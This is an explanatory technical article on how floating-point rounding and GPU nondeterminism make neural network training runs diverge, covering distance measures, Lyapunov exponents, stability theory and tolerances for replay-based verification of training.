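# How Tiny Numerical Differences Grow into Divergent Neural Network Training Runs

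## How rounding enters training and how the distance between two runs is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program starts with random weights and improves them through thousands or millions of small corrections, each computed from a small batch of examples. Running the same program twice, on the same data and with the same random choices, often produces two different networks. Computers keep a limited number of digits when they do arithmetic, so the rounding error in a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can change between runs. After one step the two runs differ very slightly. Over the following steps the difference can grow until the two networks are about as different as networks that started from different random weights. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) summarizes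 experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which flipping one bit in the starting weights was enough to cause this divergence.

The growth of these differences matters to anyone who wants to check a training run by redoing part of it, because they have to know how much an honest repetition would differ from the original.

### One step of training

A training step begins with the forward pass. The program feeds a batch of examples through the network, layer by layer, and compares the outputs with the right answers. The comparison yields one number, the loss, and lower is better. Next comes the backward pass, which computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Finally the optimizer moves the weights. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the update is

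$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of all weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the gradient of the average loss on the current batch, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and computes its move from those.

The new weights are the input of the next step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, accordingly write training as one map applied over and over:

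$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t;\ \xi_{t+1})$$

Here $\xi$ is everything besides the weights that affects a training step: which examples are in the batch, any random changes to those examples, and the unpredictable part of the hardware's arithmetic. With $\xi$ fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting weights, and training becomes a deterministic dynamical system of the kind studied in chaos theory. With Adam, $F$ acts on the running averages as well as the weights. A same-seed rerun fixes the batches and the random changes, so only the arithmetic can vary. Any arithmetic error at step 10 then passes through $F$ at step 11 and at every later step.

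### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. One group of bits, the mantissa, holds the digits, and another holds the exponent. A format's *unit roundoff* is the largest relative error that can come from storing a number within its range. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the three common formats with the number 1.00012.

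| Format | Total bits | Stored mantissa bits | Unit roundoff | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit float) | 32 | 23 | $2^{-24} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | $2^{-11} \approx 5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.0 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 16 | 7 | $2^{-8} \approx 4 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.0 |

Floating-point addition rounds each result, so regrouping a sum can change the total. This means that addition is not associative, because $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. As an extreme example, take 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$. Adding the first two gives $10^{20}$, because 0.1 is far below the last digit that the format can hold, and adding $-10^{20}$ then gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives a final result of 0.1.

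Yuan and colleagues give an example closer to ordinary training values, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can represent is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives about 1.0043, which is nearer to 1.0078125 than to 1, so the result rounds to 1.0078125. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1 again. In 32-bit floats, both orders give the same bits for these three numbers, but they differ by one unit in the last place for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

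Training programs often mix number formats. The GPU multiplies bfloat16 numbers, keeps the running sum in 32 bits, and rounds the finished sum back to bfloat16. This last rounding usually removes any disagreement in the low digits, but sometimes two nearly equal sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. One then rounds up and the other down, so a disagreement of one part in ten million grows to between one part in 256 and one part in 128. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes the same problem when 64-bit results are rounded to 32 bits, where rounding alone does not keep the results from two machines identical.

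### Where the order varies in practice

Most training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips whose many cores work at the same time. The cores finish in an unpredictable order, but that by itself doesn't make the results vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a short test in which a GPU multiplies the same two 2,048-by-2,048 bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times, and every repetition matches the reference in every bit. Each core computes its own patch of the output from start to finish and adds the products within it in a fixed sequence, so the order in which the patches are finished doesn't affect any sum.

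*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents the grouping of additions as a tree, with the input numbers at the leaves and one addition at each fork. Regrouping the additions can change the result, but swapping the two inputs of a single addition does not. Two kernels (programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU) return the same bits from the same inputs if their trees for every output match, apart from such swaps. Yang and colleagues rank the order of additions as the largest influence on the bits, ahead of the precision of the partial sums and the points at which rounding happens.

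**Atomic additions** can change the order of a sum from run to run on the same machine. When many cores add into the same memory cell, the hardware can ensure that every contribution is included without fixing their order, which then depends on the cores' timing. Modern kernels mostly avoid this, but an important exception is the backward pass of attention, the operation through which a language model relates each word to the others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in FlashAttention, a widely used implementation. Different cores process different blocks of the text and atomically add their contributions to the same gradient. Using an ordered version instead can lower the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. The *Reproducibility* page (2026) for PyTorch, the most common training framework, lists four implementations of attention. All four have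 a deterministic forward pass, but three have a backward pass that is nondeterministic by default, so training can vary between runs even when the model's answers are repeatable.

The noise from atomic additions does not always follow a bell curve. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, summed arrays of a million 64-bit numbers thousands of times. The errors approached a bell curve when atomic additions only combined partial results, but not when they performed the entire sum on NVIDIA GPUs. The reason is unclear because NVIDIA does not publish how its scheduler works.

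**Kernel selection** can also make runs differ. Several kernels usually exist for one operation, each with its own summation tree, and software picks the fastest. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which supplies kernels for image networks, has an optional mode that times the kernels at the start of a run. Because timings fluctuate, the mode may pick a different kernel the next time, even on the same machine, according to PyTorch's page. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* recommends leaving the mode off for this reason. Software updates can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues point out that a new driver may assemble the same program into different machine code.

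**Batch shape** affects rounding because kernels divide the work differently depending on the number of rows. Each core can compute whole sums when there are many rows. With few rows, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each long sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different values for that row. A verifier with less memory who splits each batch into smaller pieces therefore changes the arithmetic, even though the data stay the same.

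**Reductions across GPUs** add another layer to the tree. Large models split a single matrix multiplication across several GPUs. Each GPU sums its share of the products, and the GPUs then add their partial sums together. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that going from four GPUs to eight regroups the additions even if the procedure for combining the partial sums is deterministic. Gradients go through a similar reduction whenever several GPUs share a batch.

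The GPU model also affects the results. Chips differ in the number and size of their computing units, so libraries split the same multiplication differently on each. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU and got different results, even with the same software version, the same seed and the library's deterministic settings enabled.

Two runs on the same machine can differ because atomic additions happen in a different order, or because the software times several kernels and picks a different one as the fastest. Batch shape, device count and GPU type cause differences only when they change, which they usually do when someone else repeats the run.

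### What a seed fixes

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its pseudo-random choices, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and any random alterations. Fixing the seed fixes those choices, but it does not control which core reaches a memory cell first or which kernel a library selects for a given chip. PyTorch's documentation therefore does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

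Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that a single nondeterministic operation can make otherwise identical training runs diverge. They trained a small two-layer network 1,000 times with identical inputs, each time for ten passes through a collection of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. They removed every source of variation except one operation, which uses atomic additions to add values into selected positions of an array. The 1,000 runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Training took 0.48 seconds with the deterministic version of that operation and 0.18 seconds with the nondeterministic one, which partly explains why people keep using the nondeterministic version.

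All 1,000 networks reached similar losses. Machine-learning engineers also say that training "diverges" when the loss of a single run rises sharply, typically because the learning rate is too high, but this is different from two runs separating. Two runs can both train smoothly to the same accuracy and still end far apart in their weights. If a run's loss does rise sharply, the loss of a bitwise identical copy rises in exactly the same way, and the distance between the two runs stays zero throughout.

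### Measuring how far apart two runs are

The most direct measure compares the weights. Treat all the weights of a network as one long vector. The *relative L2 distance* between a reference $\theta$ and another network $\theta'$ is

$$d = \frac{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

that is, the ordinary straight-line distance divided by the length of the reference vector. The *cosine* $c = \theta \cdot \theta' / (\lVert\theta\rVert\,\lVert\theta'\rVert)$ measures direction only: it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the two vectors have the same length, the two measures carry the same information:

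$$d = \sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

The cosine between two weight vectors barely changes when the separation is small, since a relative distance of 1% corresponds to a cosine of 0.99995. It is useful for distinguishing a change in direction from a change in length. For example, multiplying every weight by 1.1 gives a relative distance of 0.1 and leaves the cosine at 1.

The formula also gives the distance to expect between two unrelated weight vectors. Two long vectors of independent random entries centred on zero are almost exactly at right angles, because the positive and negative products in $\theta \cdot \theta'$ nearly cancel. Their cosine is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ entries, or about 0.0002 for a network of 23 million weights. With $c = 0$, the formula gives a relative distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so a rerun that far from the original has kept none of its direction.

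Two networks that share nothing should end up about 1.41 reference lengths apart, but real networks often end up closer for reasons unrelated to stability. Some weights, such as the scale factors in normalization layers, start at the same constant value whatever the seed, so even networks from different seeds share a component. Same-seed reruns share their entire starting point. If each moves only half a reference length from it, they can end up at most one reference length apart, however chaotic the training. The fairest comparison for a rerun is therefore the measured distance between runs of the same network with different seeds.

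Weight distance has another weakness. Anyone can reorder the units inside a layer, together with the weights leading in and out of them, and the network will compute exactly the same function from a very different weight vector. So researchers also measure what lies between two networks. The *loss barrier* looks at the straight line from one weight vector to the other:

$$B = \sup_{0<\alpha<1}\ \big[\,\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\,\big]$$

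Here $\ell$ is the loss, and the last two terms interpolate between the losses of the two endpoints. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the loss on the line between them peaks at 2.0 halfway, the barrier is 1.9. If the loss surface between the two were a single bowl, the loss along the line would never rise above the interpolation and the barrier would be zero, so a clearly positive barrier means that the runs settled in different bowls. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) uses a similar measure, the rise in error above the mean of the two endpoints, for networks that share a starting point and differ in data order. Kwok and colleagues use the formula above, and they also compute the barrier after matching up the units of the two networks, because reordered units can produce a barrier too.

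*Churn* is the share of test examples on which two models give different predictions. *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, studied it for successive versions of a product, where an update can improve average accuracy and still change many individual answers for no benefit. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Below that limit, churn can vary widely. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on as little as 1% of examples, if the better one is right wherever the other is, or as much as 19%, if they never err on the same example. Churn doesn't measure changes in a model's confidence that leave its answer the same,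 but a tiny change can flip the answer on an example where two answers were nearly tied.

### Checkpoints and replay

Long training runs can crash, so training programs periodically save their state in checkpoints. A checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the step count, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators. The weights alone are enough to use the model but not to resume the run faithfully, because the Adam optimizer takes different steps if its averages are reset.

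Checkpoints also let an outsider check the work. For instance, a client who paid a company to train a model may suspect that the company skipped steps or slipped in extra data. In the protocol from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps and records the examples in each batch and the settings used. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps from the record, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and those in the trainer's next checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is at most a tolerance $\delta$.

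If replay were bitwise identical, the tolerance $\delta$ could be zero. It must be larger because each of the $k$ steps adds rounding noise and carries forward the noise from earlier steps. The tolerance has to exceed the resulting distance or honest trainers will fail the check, but if it is far larger, a dishonest trainer can alter steps and still pass.

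## The mathematics of how a small difference grows under gradient descent

A training step can shrink or stretch the difference that earlier rounding errors have left between two runs, depending on the learning rate and how sharply the loss curves. Stretching compounds, so over many steps it can matter far more than the rounding errors themselves.

### From one step to a whole segment

Suppose two runs process the same batch, one with weights $\theta_t$ and the other with weights $\theta_t + d_t$. Subtracting one SGD update from the other gives the new separation:

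$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\,[\,g_t(\theta_t + d_t) - g_t(\theta_t)\,]$$

The bracket holds the change in the gradient over the short distance $d_t$. When $d_t$ is small, that change is very nearly $H_t d_t$, where $H_t$ is the *Hessian* of the batch's loss, a square table of second derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the gradient for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. Writing $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, the rule becomes

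$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t$$

Mathematicians call this a linearisation, since it replaces a curved relationship with a straight one. A segment of $k$ steps multiplies the separation by $k$ of these matrices in turn:

$$d_k \approx (I - \eta H_{k-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0)\, d_0$$

The matrices differ from step to step because the weights move and the batch changes.

With a single weight, the Hessian is just one number, the curvature $h$, and each step multiplies the separation by $1 - \eta h$. Take a learning rate of 0.1. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9. The minus sign appears because each step overshoots the bottom of the valley, so the two runs swap sides, but the separation loses a tenth of its size each time. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and now the separation grows by a tenth at every step. Starting from $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the unit roundoff of 32-bit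 floats, it reaches $10^{-2}$ after

$$\frac{\ln(10^{-2} / 6\times 10^{-8})}{\ln 1.1} \approx 126 \text{ steps}$$

A bfloat16-sized error of $4 \times 10^{-3}$ needs only about 10 steps. Higher precision makes the initial error smaller but doesn't slow its growth. Each extra decimal digit adds 24 steps at this rate, so even the errors in 64-bit floats, which are near $10^{-16}$, would need fewer than 340.

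Negative curvature also makes a separation grow. On a ridge, where the loss falls away on both sides, a curvature of −1 multiplies the separation by +1.1 at each step. The runs move apart as fast as before, but without swapping sides. The separation therefore shrinks only while the curvature is between 0 and $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

A real network's Hessian has as many perpendicular directions as the network has weights, and along each one it acts as multiplication by a single number, an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*. If the Hessian stayed constant, the part of the separation along each direction would grow or shrink at its own rate, and the fastest-growing part would eventually dominate, though this can take many steps. A rounding error spread evenly over 23 million directions has about 1/4,800 of its length in any one of them. If only one direction has a curvature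 of 21, the part along it takes about 89 steps to become as long as the original error.

### The Lyapunov exponent

The average growth rate over many steps is the *Lyapunov exponent*:

$$\lambda = \lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{1}{k} \ln \big\lVert (I - \eta H_{k-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_0) \big\rVert$$

The double bars stand for the largest factor by which the product can lengthen any vector. After $k$ steps, a small initial separation is multiplied by roughly $e^{\lambda k}$. In the one-weight examples, $\lambda$ is $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$ for a curvature of 21 and $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.105$ for a curvature of 19. A segment has finitely many steps, so in practice one computes $\lambda$ without the limit, and the result varies from segment to segment.

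*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the curvature changes at random from batch to batch, the one-weight exponent is the average of $\ln|1 - \eta h|$. The average curvature can be a misleading guide to whether the separation grows. If the learning rate is still 0.1 and the curvature is 1 or 30 with equal chance, the mean curvature is 15.5, which is below 20, but the factors are 0.9 and −2, so the separation grows by a factor of 1.8 in a typical pair of steps. If the curvature is instead 10.5 or 40 with equal chance, the mean is above 20, but the factors, −0.05 and −3, multiply to 0.15, so a typical separation shrinks quickly.

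In that last example, the *average* squared separation still grows about 4.5-fold per step, because each 40 in an unlucky streak multiplies the separation by 3. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) tests stability using the average squared distance, and proves that smaller batches can only make SGD less stable by this measure. Ziyin and colleagues prefer the exponent because outliers barely affect it. Both measures are useful to someone who replays segments, since the exponent describes the typical segment and the average square is sensitive to rare segments where the separation grows unusually fast.

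### The edge of stability

For gradient descent on the whole dataset, the Hessian is nearly constant near a minimum, so the one-weight rule applies directly. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) state in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* that training can settle at a minimum if the sharpness there is below $2/\eta$, but not if it is above. A larger learning rate therefore rules out more of the sharp minima.

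Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training tends to end up near the limit of the safe range rather than well inside it. In their experiments, which Chemnitz and colleagues describe, full-batch gradient descent ended up at a sharpness of approximately $2/\eta$, a condition known as the *edge of stability*. The loss no longer fell at every step, as it would have if the steps had been small enough to follow the surface closely.

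At the edge of stability, each step multiplies the difference between two nearly identical runs by a factor close to −1 in the sharpest direction. A modest increase in curvature, from 19 to 21 in the example, is therefore enough to make the difference grow slowly instead of shrinking slowly. We can't determine the sign of a run's exponent just from knowing that it trains at the edge, and small batches make this even harder because each batch has its own Hessian.

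### What momentum and Adam change

Momentum adds to each step a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. The separation then depends on the last two separations:

$$d_{t+1} = (1 + \beta - \eta h)\,d_t - \beta\, d_{t-1}$$

Substituting $d_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - (1+\beta-\eta h)z + \beta = 0$. Both roots have magnitude below 1 exactly when the curvature $h$ lies between 0 and $2(1+\beta)/\eta$. With the common choice $\beta = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the upper limit is 38, compared with 20 for plain SGD. At a curvature of 21, the separation therefore shrinks by about 5% a step instead of growing by 10% as it does under plain SGD. Where the curvature is negative, momentum makes the separation grow faster, because past pushes in the same direction accumulate. At a curvature of −1, it grows by 32% a step instead of 10%.

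Adam also divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If these divisors stayed fixed, the momentum rule would still hold, with each row of the Hessian divided by its weight's divisor. Because Adam multiplies each new gradient by $1-\beta$ when adding it to the momentum average, the limit on the sharpness of this rescaled Hessian would be $2(1+\beta)/((1-\beta)\eta)$, or $38/\eta$ at the usual $\beta = 0.9$.

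But the divisors also depend on the gradients, so rounding can enter through them. Adam's first step moves each weight by almost exactly $\eta$ in the direction opposite to its gradient, almost regardless of the gradient's size. If a gradient is so close to zero that rounding decides its sign, the two runs move that weight in opposite directions and end nearly $2\eta$ apart, whereas SGD would leave a gap of only $\eta$ times the rounding error. A small constant in the divisor, usually $10^{-8}$, reduces this effect for gradients below that size. Kwok and colleagues found image networks less stable under Adam than under SGD, though they suspect the cause is the sharpness of the loss rather than this mechanism.

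### One error at the start, or a new one at every step

So far the two runs have differed by a single error at the beginning. A real rerun picks up new noise at every step. Call its size $\varepsilon$, measured in the weights: the learning rate times the error in the gradient, plus whatever the computer rounds off when it stores the new weights. If each step multiplies the old separation by $e^\lambda$ and the new noise always points the same way as the old separation, then

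$$e_{t+1} = e^{\lambda} e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

The noise from the last step arrives unmultiplied, the noise from the step before has grown once, and so on back to the first step, whose noise has grown $k-1$ times. The total is a geometric series:

$$e_k = \varepsilon\,(1 + e^{\lambda} + \dots + e^{\lambda(k-1)}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\lambda k} - 1}{e^{\lambda} - 1}$$

This is the worst case. If the noise is independent from step to step and averages to zero, the contributions partly cancel. Their squares add instead of their magnitudes, so the typical total is smaller.

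| | One error $\varepsilon$ at the start | Aligned noise $\varepsilon$ at every step | Independent noise $\varepsilon$ at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda > 0$ | $\varepsilon e^{\lambda k}$ | $\varepsilon\,(e^{\lambda k}-1)/(e^{\lambda}-1)$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{(e^{2\lambda k}-1)/(e^{2\lambda}-1)}$ |
| $\lambda = 0$ | $\varepsilon$ | $k\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$ |
| $\lambda < 0$ | fades to 0 | levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-e^{\lambda})$ | levels off at $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-e^{2\lambda}}$ |

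After many steps at 10% growth per step, aligned noise is ten times as large as a single initial error would be. This tenfold difference equals only 24 steps of growth, so 32-bit noise reaches $10^{-2}$ after 102 steps instead of 126. With bfloat16-sized noise, the separation passes $10^{-2}$ at the third step. When $\lambda$ is positive, the earliest errors make up most of the final distance, and it hardly matters whether noise continues.

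When $\lambda$ is at or below zero, almost all of the separation comes from the continuing noise. If the separation shrinks by 10% per step, aligned noise never adds up to more than $10\varepsilon$, however long the segment. At $\lambda = 0$, 10,000 steps of 32-bit noise produce a separation of $6 \times 10^{-4}$ if the noise is aligned and $6 \times 10^{-6}$ if it is independent. Additions in a random order plausibly produce nearly independent noise. A replay on a different type of GPU might not, because its kernels group every sum differently from the original GPU's and do so the same way each time, so the errors could lean in a consistent direction.

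### Guarantees for convex losses, and why they stop there

A loss is *convex* if it has no negative curvature anywhere, like a bowl. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) compared two SGD runs whose datasets differ in one of $n$ examples. They wanted to bound how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. They did this by tracking the distance between the two runs, so their argument applies equally well to rounding.

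If the loss is convex, its curvature never exceeds $h_{\max}$, and the learning rate is at most $2/h_{\max}$, a step with the same batch never increases the separation between two runs. Runs whose training sets differ in one example can then move apart only when they use that example. If no gradient is longer than $L$, their expected distance is at most $2L/n$ times the sum of the learning rates, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the curvature is also at least $h_{\min} > 0$ everywhere (*strong convexity*) and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/h_{\max}$, each step with the same batch multiplies the separation by at most $1 - \eta h_{\min}$, and the bound no longer depends on the number of steps. If the runs differ instead by rounding noise of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, their separation after $k$ steps is at most $k\varepsilon$ in the convex case and $\varepsilon/(\eta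 h_{\min})$ in the strongly convex case.

Neural network losses are not convex, so the only guarantee is that each step multiplies the separation by at most $1 + \eta h_{\max}$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and curvature of magnitude up to 21, the separation could grow by a factor of 3.1 per step, and 32-bit noise could reach $10^{-2}$ in 11 steps. Growth that fast would require a curvature of −21 in exactly the direction of the separation at every step, so the bound is very pessimistic.

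Hardt and colleagues still obtain a useful result for non-convex losses by assuming that the learning rate falls at least as fast as $c/t$, where $t$ is the step number. The growth from step $t_0$ to step $T$ is then at most about $(T/t_0)^{h_{\max}c}$, a power of the training time instead of an exponential. The exponent can be very large. A $c/t$ schedule with a learning rate of 0.1 at step 1,000 has $c = 100$, and with a maximum curvature $h_{\max}$ of 20 the exponent is 2,000. Their proof copes with this because SGD usually runs for a long time before it meets the one differing example, and the two runs are identical until then. Rounding noise starts at the first step, so a rerun has no such identical period.

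*Reproducibility in Optimization* (Ahn, Jain and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the question here. It studies how far apart two runs of the same method must be allowed to end if the computation has errors and both runs have to reach a good solution. The paper considers only convex losses. Both runs take $T$ steps and finish within $a$ of the lowest possible loss, and the errors in the gradient (or in the starting weights) have size at most $u$. The table gives the worst-case *squared* distance, up to constant factors, for the most reproducible method of the usual gradient-based kind.

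| Loss | Independent random gradient errors | Arbitrary gradient errors, such as rounding | Error only in the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex | $u^2/(Ta^2)$ | $u^2/a^2$ | $u^2$ |
| Smooth, strongly convex | $\min(u^2/T,\ a)$ | $\min(u^2,\ a)$ | $\min(u^2 e^{-cT},\ a)$ |
| Convex with kinks | $1/(Ta^2)$ | $1/(Ta^2) + u^2/a^2$ | $1/(Ta^2) + u^2$ |
| Strongly convex with kinks | $\min(1/T,\ a)$ | $\min(1/T + u^2,\ a)$ | $\min(1/T,\ a)$ |

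The first row matches the case $\lambda = 0$. With a learning rate of about $1/(aT)$, each step adds noise of size $u/(aT)$. Over $T$ steps, aligned noise adds up to $u/a$ and independent noise to $u/(a\sqrt{T})$, and squaring these gives the first two entries. Longer training with smaller steps therefore averages away independent errors, but not errors that can be biased in one direction.

When the loss has kinks, one term does not contain $u$, so even an arbitrarily small error can produce a sizeable difference. The simplest example is the loss $|x|$, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. With a learning rate of 0.1, two runs at $-10^{-8}$ and $+10^{-8}$ jump to about +0.1 and −0.1, so their separation grows ten-million-fold in one step. This growth can't be predicted from the Hessian, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. Many networks contain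 such kinks because they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ahn and colleagues suggest smoother functions and smaller learning rates as remedies.

The lower limits on irreproducibility carry over to neural networks in the sense that no method can guarantee better for every loss in a wider class that includes the convex ones. The matching guarantees don't carry over. The theory therefore shows that some irreproducibility is unavoidable in the worst case, but it gives no upper limit for an actual network.

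### Chaos without any randomness

A growing separation needs no random batches. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied ordinary gradient descent on a loss with a broad shape and fine ripples on top. One of their examples is

$$f(x) = \tfrac14(x^2-1)^2 + \tfrac{x}{8} + r\left[\sin\!\left(\tfrac{x}{r}\right) + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt2\,x}{r}\right)\right], \qquad r = 0.01$$

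The ripples are only about 0.01 high, but they are so narrow that their curvature reaches nearly 300 in magnitude. With a tiny learning rate, gradient descent would follow the ripples and settle in one of the many small dips. With a learning rate of 0.1, it steps across them, and where it lands within a ripple determines where it goes next. If the iterates fall evenly on all parts of the ripples, the average of $\ln|1-\eta h|$ is $\ln 10$, so a small separation grows about tenfold per step on average. A difference of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ would grow as large as $r$ within six steps.

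Kong and Tao prove that such dynamics are chaotic for a single weight under certain assumptions about the loss. They assume that its broad part is smooth, has a stationary point and rises without limit far away, and that the ripples look statistically alike everywhere. Then, for any fixed learning rate below a certain limit, chaos appears once the ripples are fine enough. They suggest, based on intuition and numerical examples, that noise in training data may put similar ripples on a neural network's loss, but the theorem does not cover networks with millions of weights.

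### When the sign of the exponent decides

A network with more weights than training targets to match can often fit every example perfectly. At a perfect fit the gradient is zero on every batch, so SGD stays put whichever batch comes next, and every matrix in the product is evaluated at that one point. Chemnitz and colleagues present a theorem that such a minimum is locally stable if its Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is negative, and not if $\lambda$ is positive. Locally stable means that SGD started nearby has a chance of staying close and converging to a minimum near it. The theorem requires the minimum to be "regular", a technical condition that rules out, for instance, directions that all the batch matrices keep separate from the rest. Typical minima satisfy it.

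Two runs can keep some of their differences even when this exponent is negative. Perfect fits form a continuous surface, and the theorem's $\lambda$ covers only the directions that lead away from it. Along the surface the curvature is zero, so each step multiplies a difference by exactly 1. A network with 11 million weights that fits 50,000 images, each with ten output values, has to satisfy 500,000 equations, which leaves at least 10.5 million flat directions. Rounding noise in those directions just accumulates, as $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$ or $k\varepsilon$.

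Ziyin and colleagues prove a related result for the linearised dynamics that covers certain *saddle points*, where the gradient vanishes but the loss still falls in some direction. A saddle need not push nearby runs apart if the curvature varies enough between batches. Suppose the curvature in the falling direction is 3 or −5 with equal chance. At a learning rate of 0.1, a typical pair of steps multiplies the distance from the saddle by 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, and the run escapes. At 0.15, the product is 0.55 × 1.75 ≈ 0.96, and the run moves back towards the saddle, so the larger learning rate here makes two nearby runs converge.

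### Where the linear rule breaks down

Exponential growth cannot continue for long, because the linear rule assumes that both runs see the same curvature. Once they are far enough apart to be on differently shaped parts of the loss, their separation stops growing in proportion to its size. It *saturates*. Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments give a clear example. They took an image network trained on one dataset, perturbed it at the start of training on another, and measured how far it ended from an unperturbed copy. Perturbations of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, relative to the size of the network's initial weights, led to final distances of 39.41 and 39.46. Under the linear rule the second should have been a hundred times the first. (They also found that the distance in a smaller network did not grow exponentially during training.)

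A one-weight loss shows both saturation and a subtler problem. Let the loss be $10.5\ln(1+x^2)$, which has curvature 21 at the minimum and less on the sides, and let the learning rate be 0.1. The exponent at the minimum is $\ln 1.1$, so a run that starts close to the minimum moves away from it. The run ends up alternating between $x = 0.22$ and $x = -0.22$, where the curvature is only 18.1. Two runs that start on the same side of the minimum end up alternating in sync, and their separation then shrinks by 19% at each step. Two runs that start $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart but on opposite sides end up alternating out of sync and stay 0.45 apart. The exponent at the minimum is the same for both pairs and does not predict either outcome.

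The relevant exponent for a replayed segment is that of the path training actually takes, and it depends on the curvature along that path and the batches used. Chemnitz and colleagues acknowledge that using the exponent beyond local stability is difficult, as in other chaotic systems. Their theorem also requires a point where every batch has zero gradient, which a language model that reads most of its training text only once does not reach. Finding $\lambda$ for such a run requires training two copies with slightly different weights and measuring how quickly they separate.

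## Growth rates measured in small networks

When two nearly identical copies of a network separate exponentially during training, the logarithm of the distance between them grows linearly, and the slope is the exponent. Measured exponents vary widely. The distance can nearly double at every step in small networks with a high learning rate, but it hardly grows in a small transformer late in training.

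### From two copies to one number

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, add to each starting weight a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, usually with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. This is a little below the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1. They make several perturbed copies, train them alongside the original, and define the separation $d$ as the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding weights. The exponent for that starting point is

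$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\ln\frac{\text{average of } d(\tau)}{\text{average of } d(0)}$$

where the averages run over the perturbed copies and $\tau$ is the step at which exponential growth stops. The choice of $\tau$ matters a lot. If a separation grows at 0.68 per step for 30 steps and then stays flat, $\tau = 30$ gives an exponent of 0.68 but $\tau = 200$ gives 0.10. Danovski and colleagues let a program pick the window in which an exponential curve fits best, which favours the stretch where growth is most regular.

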